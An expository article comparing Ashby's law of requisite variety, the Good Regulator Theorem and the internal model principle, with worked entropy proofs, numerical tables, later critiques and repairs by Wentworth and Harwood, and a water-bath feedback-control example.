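# The Good Regulator Theorem, the law of requisite variety and the internal model principle compared

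## What does Ashby's law of requisite variety say about control?

The law of requisite variety, the Good Regulator Theorem and the internal model principle are mathematical results about what a controller, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or a nervous system, needs in order to hold something steady despite outside disturbances. Ross Ashby published the law in 1956, Roger Conant and Ashby published the theorem in 1970, and the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the principle in 1976. Later authors often cite all three for the claim that whatever controls a system must contain a model of it. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) makes this claim most boldly. Designers had treated model-making as optional, and the paper offered a proof that it was compulsory. Ashby's law is about how many different responses a regulator has and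 how far they can reduce the effects of disturbances, and it does not mention models.

Ashby and Conant both worked in cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948 and defined as the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as Crutchfield recalls in *Requisite Complexity*. Ashby was an English psychiatrist. According to the University of Illinois Archives, he took a post in biophysics and electrical engineering at Illinois in 1960, at Heinz von Foerster's instigation, and stayed until he retired in 1970. He belonged to the Biological Computer Laboratory, which von Foerster had founded in 1957/58 as a division of the electrical engineering department, according to the historian Albert Müller. Its researchers looked to living processes for principles to guide computer design, as the University of Illinois Distributed Museum describes. Conant worked in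 the university's Department of Information Engineering in Chicago. He published a paper in 1969 on the information transfer that regulation requires, and he later edited a collection of Ashby's writings.

### The parts of a regulated system

In a water bath with a heater and a thermostat, lowering a cold flask into the water is a disturbance, D. The thermostat is the regulator, R, which engineers call a controller, and it responds by switching the heater on or leaving it off. The disturbance and the response together determine the outcome, Z, which here is the temperature of the water.

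Variety is Ashby's measure of how many distinct states something can take. He usually gave it as a logarithm, so four possible disturbances have a variety of 2 bits and eight have 3 bits. Claude Shannon's entropy, written H, refines this measure by accounting for how probable each state is. Entropy equals logarithmic variety when all states are equally likely and is smaller otherwise. The conditional entropy H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response R once the disturbance D is known. It is zero for a regulator that always responds to a given disturbance in the same way.

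A one-to-one mapping sends different inputs to different outputs, so an observer could work out the input from the output. A many-to-one mapping sends some different inputs to the same output, so the observer can't tell those inputs apart. The goal of regulation is a many-to-one mapping from disturbances to outcomes, ideally with only one outcome.

A regulator can get its information from the cause of a disturbance or from the error that results. Conant and Ashby gave the example of a cow, whose brain raises heat production when its blood cools, which is action on the error. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its blood temperature rises without first falling, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Ashby regarded action on the error as inherently imperfect because the regulator receives its information through the outcome, so the steadier it holds the outcome, the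 less information reaches it. His argument applies to disturbances that are new each time. Francis and Wonham later treated disturbances that follow a fixed pattern, where the error can die away to zero.

### Counting responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. The disturbance picks a row, the regulator picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. He required that no outcome appear twice in the same column, so if the regulator's response is fixed, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

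The law follows by counting. Suppose there are r disturbances and c responses. Each response can produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so c responses can produce it for at most c disturbances. Covering all r disturbances therefore takes at least r/c different outcomes. In logarithms, the variety of the outcome cannot fall below the variety of the disturbance minus the variety of the regulator. Ashby summarized this by saying that only "variety can destroy variety". In his everyday example, a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and lighting needs a camera with at least twenty settings to bring every negative to the same quality.

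The law sets a minimum number of distinct outcomes, but a regulator may not be able to reach it. In one of Ashby's tables, with nine disturbances and three responses, the minimum is three outcomes. Every strategy for that table allows at least five, because the same outcomes aren't available against enough of the disturbances.

### The entropy form, line by line

Ashby also proved a version for entropies, which covers disturbances of unequal probability. It runs as follows.

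1. H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R). Both sides equal H(R,D), the joint uncertainty of response and disturbance.
2. H(D|R) ≤ H(Z|R). This is the restriction on the columns again. With the response fixed, different disturbances give different outcomes, so the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance.
3. H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(Z|R), from putting line 2 into line 1.
4. H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z), because learning the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain.
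5. H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(Z), from lines 3 and 4, and so

**H(Z) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).**

Line 2 depends on the system, but the other lines hold for any three variables, whatever the causal links between them. The lower bound on H(Z) is smallest when H(R|D) is zero, which gives H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R). This is the counting result in terms of entropy.

A small table illustrates the law. Suppose the disturbance D is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, the regulator's response is R, and the outcome is (D + R) mod 4, the remainder when D + R is divided by 4.

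| Disturbance | Response 0 | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose first that the regulator has only responses 0 and 1. The disturbance carries 2 bits and the regulator at most 1, so at least 2 − 1 = 1 bit must remain in the outcome. The regulator can achieve this minimum by giving response 0 to disturbances 0 and 2, and response 1 to disturbances 1 and 3. The outcomes for disturbances 0, 1, 2 and 3 are then 0, 2, 2 and 0, so there are two equally likely values, or 1 bit. With all four responses, the minimum drops to 2 − 2 = 0 bits. The regulator can achieve this by giving responses 0, 3, 2 and 1 to disturbances 0, 1, 2 and 3, which makes every outcome 0.

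### Where the assumption fails

One of Ashby's own exercises breaks the restriction on columns. A butler is expecting one of three guests but does not know which. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B gin or brandy, and Mr C red wine, brandy or sherry; the cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Gin and sherry are enough to please whoever comes, because both men drink sherry. If the outcome is "a contented guest", it appears twice in the sherry column, and the butler needs fewer drinks than there are possible guests. Outcomes can repeat in this way because of the environment or because the goal is tolerant. Ashby extended the law to cover such cases: if an outcome can occur up to k times in a column, the floor drops by a further log k.

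Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that the law is a "limited tautology", and that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of contrary phenomena. Ashby had already granted the first point. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it is a statement about which arrangements of a rectangular table are possible. The second point is stronger. The proof cannot settle whether different disturbances lead to different outcomes in a factory or an animal, or how much they overlap, so anyone who applies the law there has to find out.

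### Enough responses, wrongly matched

If the regulator in the table has all four responses but picks among them at random, ignoring the disturbance, it has as much variety as it could need and still controls nothing. Each outcome from 0 to 3 remains equally likely, so the outcome carries the full 2 bits, as it would with no regulator. The floor calculated from repertoire alone, H(D) − H(R), is still zero, so it does not show that the regulator has failed.

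The full inequality does register it. For the random regulator H(R|D) is 2 bits, so the floor is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. The quantity H(R) − H(R|D) is what information theorists call the mutual information between response and disturbance, I(R;D): the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Ashby's inequality is therefore the same as

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − I(R;D).

On this reading, the law limits regulation by how closely the responses follow the disturbances, and the size of the repertoire matters because it limits how closely they can. Ashby himself drew the parallel with communication. Shannon had proved that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information the channel carries, and Ashby held that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel. Both readings survive in *Law of Requisite Variety*,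 an entry in the online cybernetics reference Principia Cybernetica Web, which gives one version about variety in the regulator and another about the information available for selecting an action.

Even the version of the law that uses information doesn't specify which response should go with which disturbance. If the regulator's response equals the disturbance, the response carries complete information about it, so I(R;D) is 2 bits and the floor is zero. But the outcomes are 0, 2, 0 and 2, which still have one bit of variation because the responses are paired with the wrong disturbances.

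Some cyberneticians have proposed separate laws to fill the gap. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* states that a regulator must also "know" which action to select. In the simplest case, this knowledge is a one-to-one mapping from disturbances to actions. A thermostat's mapping has two rules, one of which is to heat when the temperature is too low. A companion entry on the same site, *Law of Requisite Constraint*, adds that a system without such knowledge to restrict its choices would have to try actions blindly, and its chance of success would shrink as the variety of disturbances grew. Both entries sensibly describe what a working regulator has, but neither offers a proof comparable to Ashby's.

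### Information as the limit on feedback

In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound in which information about the system appears openly. They considered a system in an uncertain state X, a controller in a state C that selects an action, and the system's new state X′. The controller's achievement is the entropy it removes, ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). Under open-loop control the action is independent of the system's state; under closed-loop, or feedback, control it depends on a measurement of that state. Their theorem is

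ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C).

Each bit of information that the controller gathers can thus remove at most one bit more than the controller could have removed without looking.

The open-loop term is there because some actions reduce uncertainty without any information about the state. A hand brake brings a car to rest whatever its speed was. This is a many-to-one action, and it erases differences in speed without measuring them. One-to-one actions only rearrange the possible states, so they remove no uncertainty when the controller applies them blindly, without measuring the state. The simplest case is a system that is either 0 or 1 and a controller that can leave it alone or flip it. Blind flipping never reduces the uncertainty, but a controller with a perfect sensor can remove all of it by flipping the system only when it is 1, which always leaves it at 0.

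Touchette and Lloyd's longer 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, repeated the example with a sensor that errs with probability e. If the two states are equally likely and the sensor is wrong one time in ten, feedback removes about 0.53 of the 1 bit, exactly the information that the sensor delivers. The paper also gave a new proof. Once the controller has a reading c, it acts as an open-loop controller on the narrower range of states compatible with c. It can remove no more entropy from that range than the best blind action could remove from any starting distribution. Averaging over the readings gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH(open), and since H(X′) is at least H(X′|C), the theorem follows. ΔH(open) has to be the maximum over all starting distributions, because an action that removes little entropy from the original distribution may remove much more from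 the narrower one.

A test of the bound used the logistic map, a short equation whose values vary chaotically, and a known method that holds the value near a target by slightly adjusting the equation's parameter. At the most unstable of four targets, a small interval of values stretches by a factor of about 1.7 at each step, so the theorem implies that the controller cannot confine the value to a range narrower than about 1.7 times the sensor's resolution. In simulations of about ten thousand trajectories, the results stayed above the bound. They were close to it when the sensor rounded to a grid and well above it when the sensor added random noise.

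In Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, let X be the disturbance D, C the response R and X′ the outcome Z. Ashby's restriction on the columns makes every response a one-to-one action, so the open-loop term is zero and the theorem becomes Ashby's inequality, H(Z) ≥ H(D) − I(R;D). His extension to repeated outcomes corresponds to the open-loop term. Touchette and Lloyd went beyond Ashby by deriving that term from the available actions, where he had assumed it, and by making information central to the result. Ashby had set H(R|D) to zero and discussed mostly variety.

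Like the law, the bound measures how spread out the final states are, not whether they are the desired ones, so a water bath held steadily at the wrong temperature scores as well as one held at the right temperature. Touchette and Lloyd described the ability to limit entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended this analysis to convex cost functions. Such functions can penalise distance from a target.

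The argument therefore moves from capacity towards knowledge, but only a short way. When blind action cannot remove some of the uncertainty, a controller must have information about the system's current state, which a wire from a sensor can carry. This differs from knowledge of how the system works, and mutual information does not distinguish the two. Swapping the thermostat's two responses, so that it heats the water when the water is too warm, leaves I(X;C) at that step unchanged. In an ordinary thermostat, the engineer who wired it matched each reading to the right response.

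## What does the Good Regulator Theorem prove, and what does it add to Ashby's law?

The Good Regulator Theorem is about this matching of responses to states, and it proves much less than its title claims. The title of the 1970 paper says that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The abstract narrows the claim to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple", and adds that these must be isomorphic with the system, which would ordinarily mean that the two correspond one to one. Conant and Ashby then prove a still narrower claim about the simplest optimal regulator R of a reguland S, which is the rest of the system, on which R acts. A mapping h from S to R connects the reguland's states to this regulator's actions, so anyone who knows the state can tell what the regulator will do. Knowing the action may not reveal the state, because h may send several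 states to the same action.

Readers have complained about this gap. The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck on the paper because it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and doesn't clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion. He offered a guess at its core. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the researcher John Wentworth wrote that the original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he had seen.

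### What "optimal", "simplest" and "model" mean

In Conant and Ashby's airport example, the control tower is the regulator, the reguland's states include the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel, and snow is a disturbance. The regulator's action R and the reguland's state S together determine the outcome Z through a function ψ.

An optimal regulator makes the entropy H(Z) as small as its available actions allow. Conant and Ashby considered two other standards: keeping the outcome inside a set G of good outcomes, and keeping its root-mean-square size small. They preferred entropy because it also works for outcomes with no numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

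The simplest optimal regulator, in the theorem's sense, is one without needless randomness. If two actions would have the same result, a regulator that chooses between them at random is more complex than one that always takes the first. The proof uses no other measure of complexity, such as the number of parts or the amount of computing.

Conant and Ashby found "model" harder to define. Their examples included a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and a subway map that gets only the connections right. They found no natural boundary between models and other things, and mathematics did not supply one, since there seemed to be "as many definitions possible to isomorphism as to model". They admitted that adjusting the definitions could make almost any assertion true, including their own title.

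The definition they settled on compares how the regulator and the reguland respond to a common input i, such as a disturbance. If σ(i) is the state that results and ρ(i) is the regulator's action, then R models S when

ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) for every i.

The regulator must therefore take the same action for any two disturbances that put the reguland in the same state. Conant and Ashby also list a definition from the theory of machines that would have required the mapping to preserve how each state leads to the next as well. The theorem doesn't require this, so a regulator can satisfy it without reproducing anything about how the reguland changes over time.

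### The proof

The proof takes as given the function ψ and the probability of each state. It describes a regulator by p(R|S), the probability of each action in each state. Together these determine the probability of each outcome, and therefore H(Z).

The main step is a lemma that under an optimal regulator, each state leads to only one outcome. Suppose instead that in some state s, the regulator sometimes takes action r₁, with outcome z₁, and sometimes r₂, with a different outcome z₂. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in state s only, changes the overall probabilities of z₁ and z₂ but not their sum. If the shift is towards whichever outcome is already more probable overall, or in either direction if they are equal, the two probabilities become more unequal. With their sum fixed, this always lowers entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal.

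The table from the previous section, with S in place of D, provides a numerical example. The four states 0 to 3 are equally likely, the outcome is (S + R) mod 4, and the regulator has only responses 0 and 1. Suppose it gives response 1 to states 1 and 3, gives response 0 to state 2, and chooses its response to state 0 by tossing a coin. Outcomes 0, 1 and 2 then have probabilities 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2, and H(Z) is about 1.41 bits. State 0 can lead to outcome 0 or outcome 1, and outcome 0 is the more probable overall. If the regulator always gives response 0 to state 0, H(Z) falls to 1 bit, which is the minimum.

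The lemma still allows some randomness. If the regulator had a second response with the same effects as response 0, it could alternate between the two without affecting any outcome. The second step removes this randomness by choosing one of the actions used in each state and giving it probability 1. By the lemma, all the actions used in a given state lead to the same outcome, so H(Z) does not change. Every probability in p(R|S) is now 0 or 1, so the action is a function of the state, namely h.

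To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby also assumed that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. The table shows that this assumption can be false. Giving response 0 to even states and response 1 to odd ones produces outcomes 0 and 2, while the opposite rule produces outcomes 1 and 3, and both leave 1 bit of entropy in the outcomes. The lemma still holds, because its proof compares a regulator only with a slightly altered version of itself.

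### How much of the state the mapping keeps

With two responses, the optimal h in the table shows only whether the state is odd or even, so the response carries 1 of the 2 bits of information about S. By Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the reguland, although it does not distinguish state 0 from state 2. With four responses, an optimal h is one-to-one, so the abstract's word "isomorphic" fits in its ordinary sense.

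The best mapping also depends on how often each state occurs. Suppose the regulator has two responses and the states 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Giving response 0 to even states still leaves 1 bit in the outcome, but the opposite rule now leaves only 0.72 bits, because it gives the two common states the same outcome. The optimal h has therefore changed with the same table. Conant and Ashby noted that a reguland whose statistics drift needs a "time-varying model".

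So h is a rule for what to do in each state. Principia Cybernetica Web calls its own law of requisite knowledge equivalent to the 1970 result. That is fair if a model is only a mapping, because a thermostat's two rules then count as a model. The equivalence does not support the idea that the regulator contains a description of how the reguland works.

### How the theorem relates to the law

*The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (Conant, 1969) links the two results historically. It tied regulation to "transinformation", an older name for mutual information, between the regulator and the system. For regulators that act on the cause of a disturbance, Conant stressed the importance of channel capacity, as Ashby had. The 1970 paper credits this work with suggesting that modelling might be a necessary part of regulation. Ashby had counted responses, Conant measured the information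 that the regulator shares with the system, and the theorem then described the form that this dependence can take.

Neither result implies the other. The law sets a lower bound on H(Z), and the theorem describes a regulator that reaches the lowest achievable H(Z), which may be higher than the bound. If the regulator in the table has responses 0, 1 and 2, and the four states are equally likely, the bound is 2 − log₂3, or about 0.42 bits. No regulator reaches it. The best regulator can bring three of the four states to one outcome, which leaves H(Z) at about 0.81 bits. The theorem applies to that regulator but doesn't give either number. The theorem doesn't follow from the law, because good and bad regulators both satisfy Ashby's inequality.

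The two results also rest on different assumptions. Ashby's law assumes that different disturbances produce different outcomes whenever the response is fixed. The Good Regulator Theorem allows any function ψ, but its conclusion covers only regulators that achieve the minimum.

The theorem adds only a little to Ashby's law. Ashby had mostly discussed regulators whose response is a function of the disturbance. The theorem shows that a designer who can observe the state loses nothing by considering only regulators of this kind, because some regulator that doesn't use randomness always does as well as any that does.

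### Only some optimal regulators are models

The proof shows that if an optimal regulator exists, then there is also an optimal regulator whose action is a function of the state. It does not show that every optimal regulator has this property. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point this out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) and credit Baez and Wentworth with noticing it earlier. Conant and Ashby conceded the point in their comments on the theorem, but said that the exceptions are all "unnecessarily complex".

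This reply defends the theorem but not the word "every" in the paper's title. The appeal to simplicity is also open to doubt. Thobani points out in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that a regulator without noise may take more work to design than one with some noise, so an engineer might reasonably call the noisy one simpler.

### Direct access to the state

Conant and Ashby introduce a regulator that receives information about disturbances, but their proof lets the regulator's action depend directly on S, the state of the system being regulated. As Wentworth notes, this assumes the regulator has perfect information about that system, and a device that merely copied S to its output would count as a model of it.

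His first remedy is to give the regulator an observation X and assume that X is detailed enough to determine the state S. The old proof still works, and its conclusion is no longer trivial. The simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it worked out S from X and ignored everything else in X. It need not actually do this, because a fixed list pairing each observation with an action could produce the same behaviour.

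Often the observation X does not fully determine the state S. Wentworth handled this case by having the regulator maximize expected utility, the average value of the outcomes on some numerical scale, instead of minimizing entropy. The best responses then depend only on the posterior, the probability of each state given the observation, so the simplest optimal regulator responds in the same way to any two observations with the same posterior. He was unsure whether this also held for entropy, where the best response to one observation can depend on the response to another.

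Alfred Harwood proved that it does in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025). Suppose a regulator randomises between two actions after some observation, and the rest of its behaviour is fixed. The distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the distributions each action would give alone. A mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the weighted average of their entropies, so at least one of the actions, chosen every time, gives lower entropy than the mixture. Randomising can be optimal only if both actions give the same distribution, in which case it is unnecessary. A similar argument covers two observations with the same posterior. Harwood's proof also allows some randomness in the outcome itself and drops the assumption of a single optimal distribution. He stresses that all these versions describe the regulator's behaviour and do not determine its internal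 structure.

The theorem is harder to apply to feedback. In comments on Harwood's earlier explainer, *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Richard Kennaway objected that a room thermostat measures the room's temperature, which is Z, not S. He argued that the theorem therefore excludes every controller that senses the variable it controls. Harwood replied that one can unroll the loop into steps, with the temperature at each step feeding into the next. Kennaway answered that a thermostat works in continuous time and has no steps. Harwood's generalised theorem does seem to cover a single step, if the present temperature is the observation X and the next temperature is the outcome. But that theorem is about the best single choice, so it does not describe a loop that runs for hours.

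### Constant actions

Thobani describes a golfer whose putter can point at any angle from 60 to 120 degrees. The reguland's state is the location of the hole. The ground slopes so that the ball always goes in, so every regulator is optimal, and the simplest ones keep the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a function of the hole's location, so it satisfies the theorem, but the angle carries no information about where the hole is.

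The example is sound, and it shows that the theorem alone does not guarantee any modelling. One reply is that nothing needed regulating, so there was nothing to model. Ashby's law makes this reply more exact. Where his assumption holds, the law requires the response to carry at least H(S) − H(Z) bits about the state. A constant response carries none, so it cannot reduce the outcome's entropy. The golf course violates the assumption completely, because every hole location gives the same outcome. In systems that satisfy the assumption, the theorem shows that a function of the state is enough, and the law adds a minimum on how much information that function must keep.

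### Reliably bad outcomes

An outcome can have low entropy and still be bad, as in the water bath held steadily at the wrong temperature. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, a critic of the theorem gave the more awkward case of a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights the garbage succeeds only some of the time, so the outcome varies. One that does nothing gets filthy streets every time, so its outcome has lower entropy and it ranks as the better regulator by that measure.

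Another participant replied that a "good regulator" in this paper is one that keeps the outcome regular, and that Conant and Ashby openly adopted this definition. They did, but they had first introduced regulation as a way to reach good outcomes, and they then applied the theorem to the brain as a regulator for survival. Thobani passes on a reviewer's more generous reading, that Conant and Ashby may have thought confining the outcome was the hard part and where to confine it was a matter of choice. This is true of the table with four responses, where the regulator can hold the outcome at any value from 0 to 3, but not of the city.

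Wentworth himself replied that one can recast utility as entropy. He subtracts a constant so that every utility U is negative, and lets the outcome Z be a string of random coin flips with an entropy of −U bits. A result with utility −3 then produces three fair flips, and a worse result produces more, so a regulator that minimises H(Z) tends to avoid bad results. The match between entropy and utility is exact only if each regulator's utility is certain, since otherwise H(Z) also includes the information that the string carries about U. With finitely many utility levels and regulators to compare, multiplying all utilities by a large enough number makes this extra term too small to matter. Wentworth granted that the 1970 proof doesn't cover his construction, in which Z is partly random, but Harwood's later proof allows for that.

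### Wentworth's repair

None of these replies shows that a regulator contains a model. To get that conclusion, Wentworth changed the problem. The regulator first receives data X and stores a summary of it, M. Later it receives further data Y, which settles what task it faces, and it must then choose its action from M and Y alone. He proved that M is equivalent to the posterior over S given X, under four conditions:

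1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximal expected utility.
2. The information arrives in at least two rounds, so the regulator has to store something from the first.
3. Storage is costly, and M contains as little information as optimal decisions allow.
4. The tasks are varied enough. Whenever two values of X give different posteriors, at least one value of Y calls for different actions.

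The proof compares two values of X. If they give the same posterior, the same strategy is best for both, so storing different summaries would waste information. If they give different posteriors, some task requires different actions for them. The regulator can no longer consult X when it chooses an action, so the summary M must record the difference. M therefore distinguishes two values of X exactly when their posteriors differ, which means it must encode the whole posterior, in any form.

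The table can illustrate the fourth condition. Suppose X reveals the state exactly. In one task, the regulator has responses 0 and 1, and outcomes 0 and 2 both count as success. If this is the only task, M needs to record only whether the state is odd or even. If there is also a second task, with all four responses available and only outcome 0 counting as success, states 0 and 2 need different responses, as do states 1 and 3, so M must record the full state.

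This improves on the 1970 theorem because it concerns something inside the regulator and rules out a constant summary whenever the posteriors differ. But its conditions are demanding. A regulator can store less than the posterior if it has one fixed task or is only nearly optimal, and it may store more if it has spare memory. M also contains an estimate of the state, while knowledge of how states and actions produce outcomes remains in the rule that turns M and Y into an action, unless S is defined to include the unknown facts about how the system works.

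A later post, *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, called results of this kind an obvious corollary of the minimal map theorem, which says that the smallest summary of X that keeps all its information about S is equivalent to the posterior. It also argued that maximising a fixed utility requires a model of the utility, not of the whole environment. Wentworth agreed about the original theorem and partly agreed about his own. The first point makes the result somewhat less novel, but the second fits his fourth condition, which makes all of the information about S worth keeping.

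## What does the internal model principle prove, and what does it say is modelled?

The internal model principle deals with feedback loops that run over time, which the Good Regulator Theorem does not describe well. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) asked what a controller needs to hold the error at exactly zero and keep it there when the system's parameters change slightly. They proved that, for linear systems, the controller needs feedback of the variable it regulates and, inside the feedback loop, a copy of the dynamics of the external signals. They followed this with *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976).

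The outside signals are disturbances and moving targets. Control theorists treat them as the output of an exosystem, a process that the controller cannot influence. The principle requires a model of the exosystem but not of the process under control, which is called the plant. Conant and Ashby's title suggests something closer to a model of the plant.

### Removing a constant error

Let y be the number of degrees by which a water bath is above its target temperature, u the heater's output relative to its usual level, and d a disturbance, such as heat from a nearby pipe. Suppose that

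dy/dt = −ay + bu + d,

where a is the rate at which the bath returns to its target by itself and b is the strength of the heater. Take a = b = 1 and a constant d = 2. If the controller does nothing, y settles where dy/dt is zero, at 2 degrees.

A proportional controller responds in proportion to the present error. With u = −9y, the bath settles where −y − 9y + 2 = 0, leaving an error of 0.2 degrees. Raising the 9 to 99 cuts the error to 0.02, but no finite multiplier removes it, because the response shrinks with the error.

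Another controller ignores y and cancels the disturbance in advance, with u = −2. This works perfectly if b is 1. If b is really 1.1, the correction is 2.2 instead of 2, and the bath settles at −0.2 degrees.

An integral controller also adds up the error over time. Let x be the running total, so that dx/dt = y, and let u = −9y − 9x. The bath can settle only when x stops changing, which requires y = 0. With b = 1, x settles at about 0.222, and the term −9x supplies the −2 that cancels the disturbance. With b = 1.1, x settles at about 0.202, and −9x supplies about −1.82, which again cancels the disturbance. The loop settles for every positive a and b, so the designer doesn't need to know either exactly.

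| Controller | Final error if b = 1 | Final error if b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Proportional | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Cancelling in advance | 0 | −0.2 |
| Proportional and integral | 0 | 0 |

Engineers knew of this contrast long before the theorem. Wonham (2018) writes in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* that the theory of the 1930s implied that feedback alone reduces the error only if the controller reacts very strongly, while feedback with an internal model removes it with a moderate reaction.

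### Why the controller needs a copy

A constant disturbance obeys the equation dd/dt = 0. When the error is zero, the integrator obeys the same equation, dx/dt = 0, and in this sense it is a model of the exosystem.

The example also shows why the controller needs it. To hold y at zero, the heater must supply u = −d/b. The error signal is then zero, so the controller must maintain this output without using that signal. Measuring d would not be enough, because the right output also depends on b, which may have changed. The controller therefore needs a part, such as an integrator, whose value is set by earlier errors and can stay at any of a range of levels while the error is zero.

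If the disturbance is a sine wave, the controller must keep producing a sine wave of the same frequency while the error is zero, which takes an oscillator. When d = 2 sin 2t, the proportional controller leaves an error that swings by about 0.196 degrees either way, and the integral controller barely reduces this, to 0.194. If the integrator is replaced with an oscillator driven by the error, d²x/dt² = −4x + y, and u = −9y − 9 dx/dt, the error dies away completely, again for every positive a and b. An error that persisted at this frequency would drive the oscillator at its natural frequency, so the oscillations would grow without limit, which cannot happen in a stable loop.

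The oscillator has the disturbance's frequency built in, and feedback sets the size and timing of its output. A controller that must handle several kinds of signal needs a part for each kind. For example, the lecture chapter *Output regulation and internal model principle* sets the problem of tracking a sine wave despite an unknown constant disturbance. A robust controller for this problem needs an oscillator for the sine wave and an integrator for the constant disturbance.

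The copied frequency must be exact. If the disturbance is 2 sin 2.1t, the oscillator above leaves an error of about 0.044 degrees. Regulation therefore stays exact under small changes in the plant, but not under small changes in the exosystem's frequency. In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) argue that requiring an exact internal generator demands unrealistic calibration. They propose regulating only discrete events along a signal's path, without calibrating its continuous course.

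*Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (Laakkonen, 2017) gives a general form of the linear result. A controller regulates robustly if it stabilises its plant and removes the error for every plant that it stabilises. A stabilising controller does this if and only if each of its channels, from each error to each control output, contains all of the signal generator's unstable dynamics. "Unstable" here includes constants and steady oscillations, because they do not die away. The controller does not need to contain the dynamics of signals that fade by themselves. Because the condition is sufficient, engineers can also use it to design controllers.

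### A model of a pattern

The numbers a and b appear nowhere in the integrator or the oscillator. The designer still needs some knowledge of the plant to choose the multipliers, but only rough knowledge. For example, if b were −1, turning up the heater would cool the bath, and the same controller would drive the temperature away from its target. Cancelling the disturbance in advance requires the exact value of b, which is much closer to needing a model of the plant.

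The exosystem doesn't have to be a real object either. In *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (1976), Wonham called it a "convenient fiction" for specifying the signals that a controller must handle. The constant disturbance in the example could come from a hot pipe, a sunny window or a badly set heater. The integrator would be the same in each case, because it models only the fact that the disturbance stays constant.

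### Can error feedback be perfect?

The integral controller acts only on the error, and its error goes to zero. Conant and Ashby thought error-controlled regulation could not achieve this, and called it "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some variation in the outcome would always remain.

As Ashby had argued, a steady outcome cuts off the regulator's information, but this matters only if the regulator needs more of it. In the water bath, the controller receives all the information it needs while the temperature is still off target. The errors from that period add up to 2/9, and the integrator then holds this value, which remains correct as long as the disturbance is constant.

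Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, proved a bound that shows exactly where the 1970 claim holds. They considered any loop that runs in steps, where the error eₖ is the disturbance dₖ plus a correction that depends only on earlier errors. Those errors depend in turn only on earlier disturbances and the starting state, which they assumed to be independent of the disturbances. The correction therefore cannot remove any uncertainty about dₖ that remains once the earlier disturbances are known:

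h(eₖ) ≥ h(dₖ | d₀, …, dₖ₋₁).

Here h is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities. The bound sets a minimum on the typical size of the error for any controller and any plant, linear or not. Suppose the disturbance at each step equals the previous one plus a normally distributed random change with a standard deviation of 0.1. The root-mean-square error then cannot be less than 0.1. As the random changes shrink towards zero, the disturbance approaches a constant and the minimum approaches zero.

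So Conant and Ashby were wrong that error control always leaves some variation. It can remove all of it in the long run if the disturbance follows a pattern that the controller copies. Their claim does hold before the loop has settled, and when the disturbance is partly unpredictable.

### Wonham's version for sets

The linear proofs leave open whether the principle holds for other kinds of system. Wonham's 1976 paper extended it to abstract automata, and the 2018 note restates it with ordinary sets and functions. The exosystem, controller and plant together move from state to state in steps, and some of their joint states form a target set in which the error is zero. Wonham makes four assumptions:

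1. Internal stability: from any starting state, the system eventually enters, and stays in, a set of states where the exosystem's state determines those of the controller and the plant.
2. Perfect regulation: all the states in this final set belong to the target set.
3. Error feedback: while the system is in the target set, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. The controller is then autonomous, meaning that nothing outside drives it.
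4. Exosystem detectability: while regulation is perfect, someone who watched only the controller's states over time could work out the state of the exosystem.

Three conclusions follow:

1. During perfect regulation, a single rule gives the controller's next state from its present one.
2. This rule keeps the controller in step with the exosystem. Whenever the exosystem moves to its next state, the controller's own rule takes it to the matching state.
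3. Different exosystem states go with different controller states, so the copy leaves nothing out.

The third conclusion has a short proof. Suppose two different exosystem states corresponded to the same controller state. Because the controller is autonomous, it would pass through the same sequence of states in both cases. Someone observing only the controller could not then tell the two exosystem states apart, which contradicts detectability.

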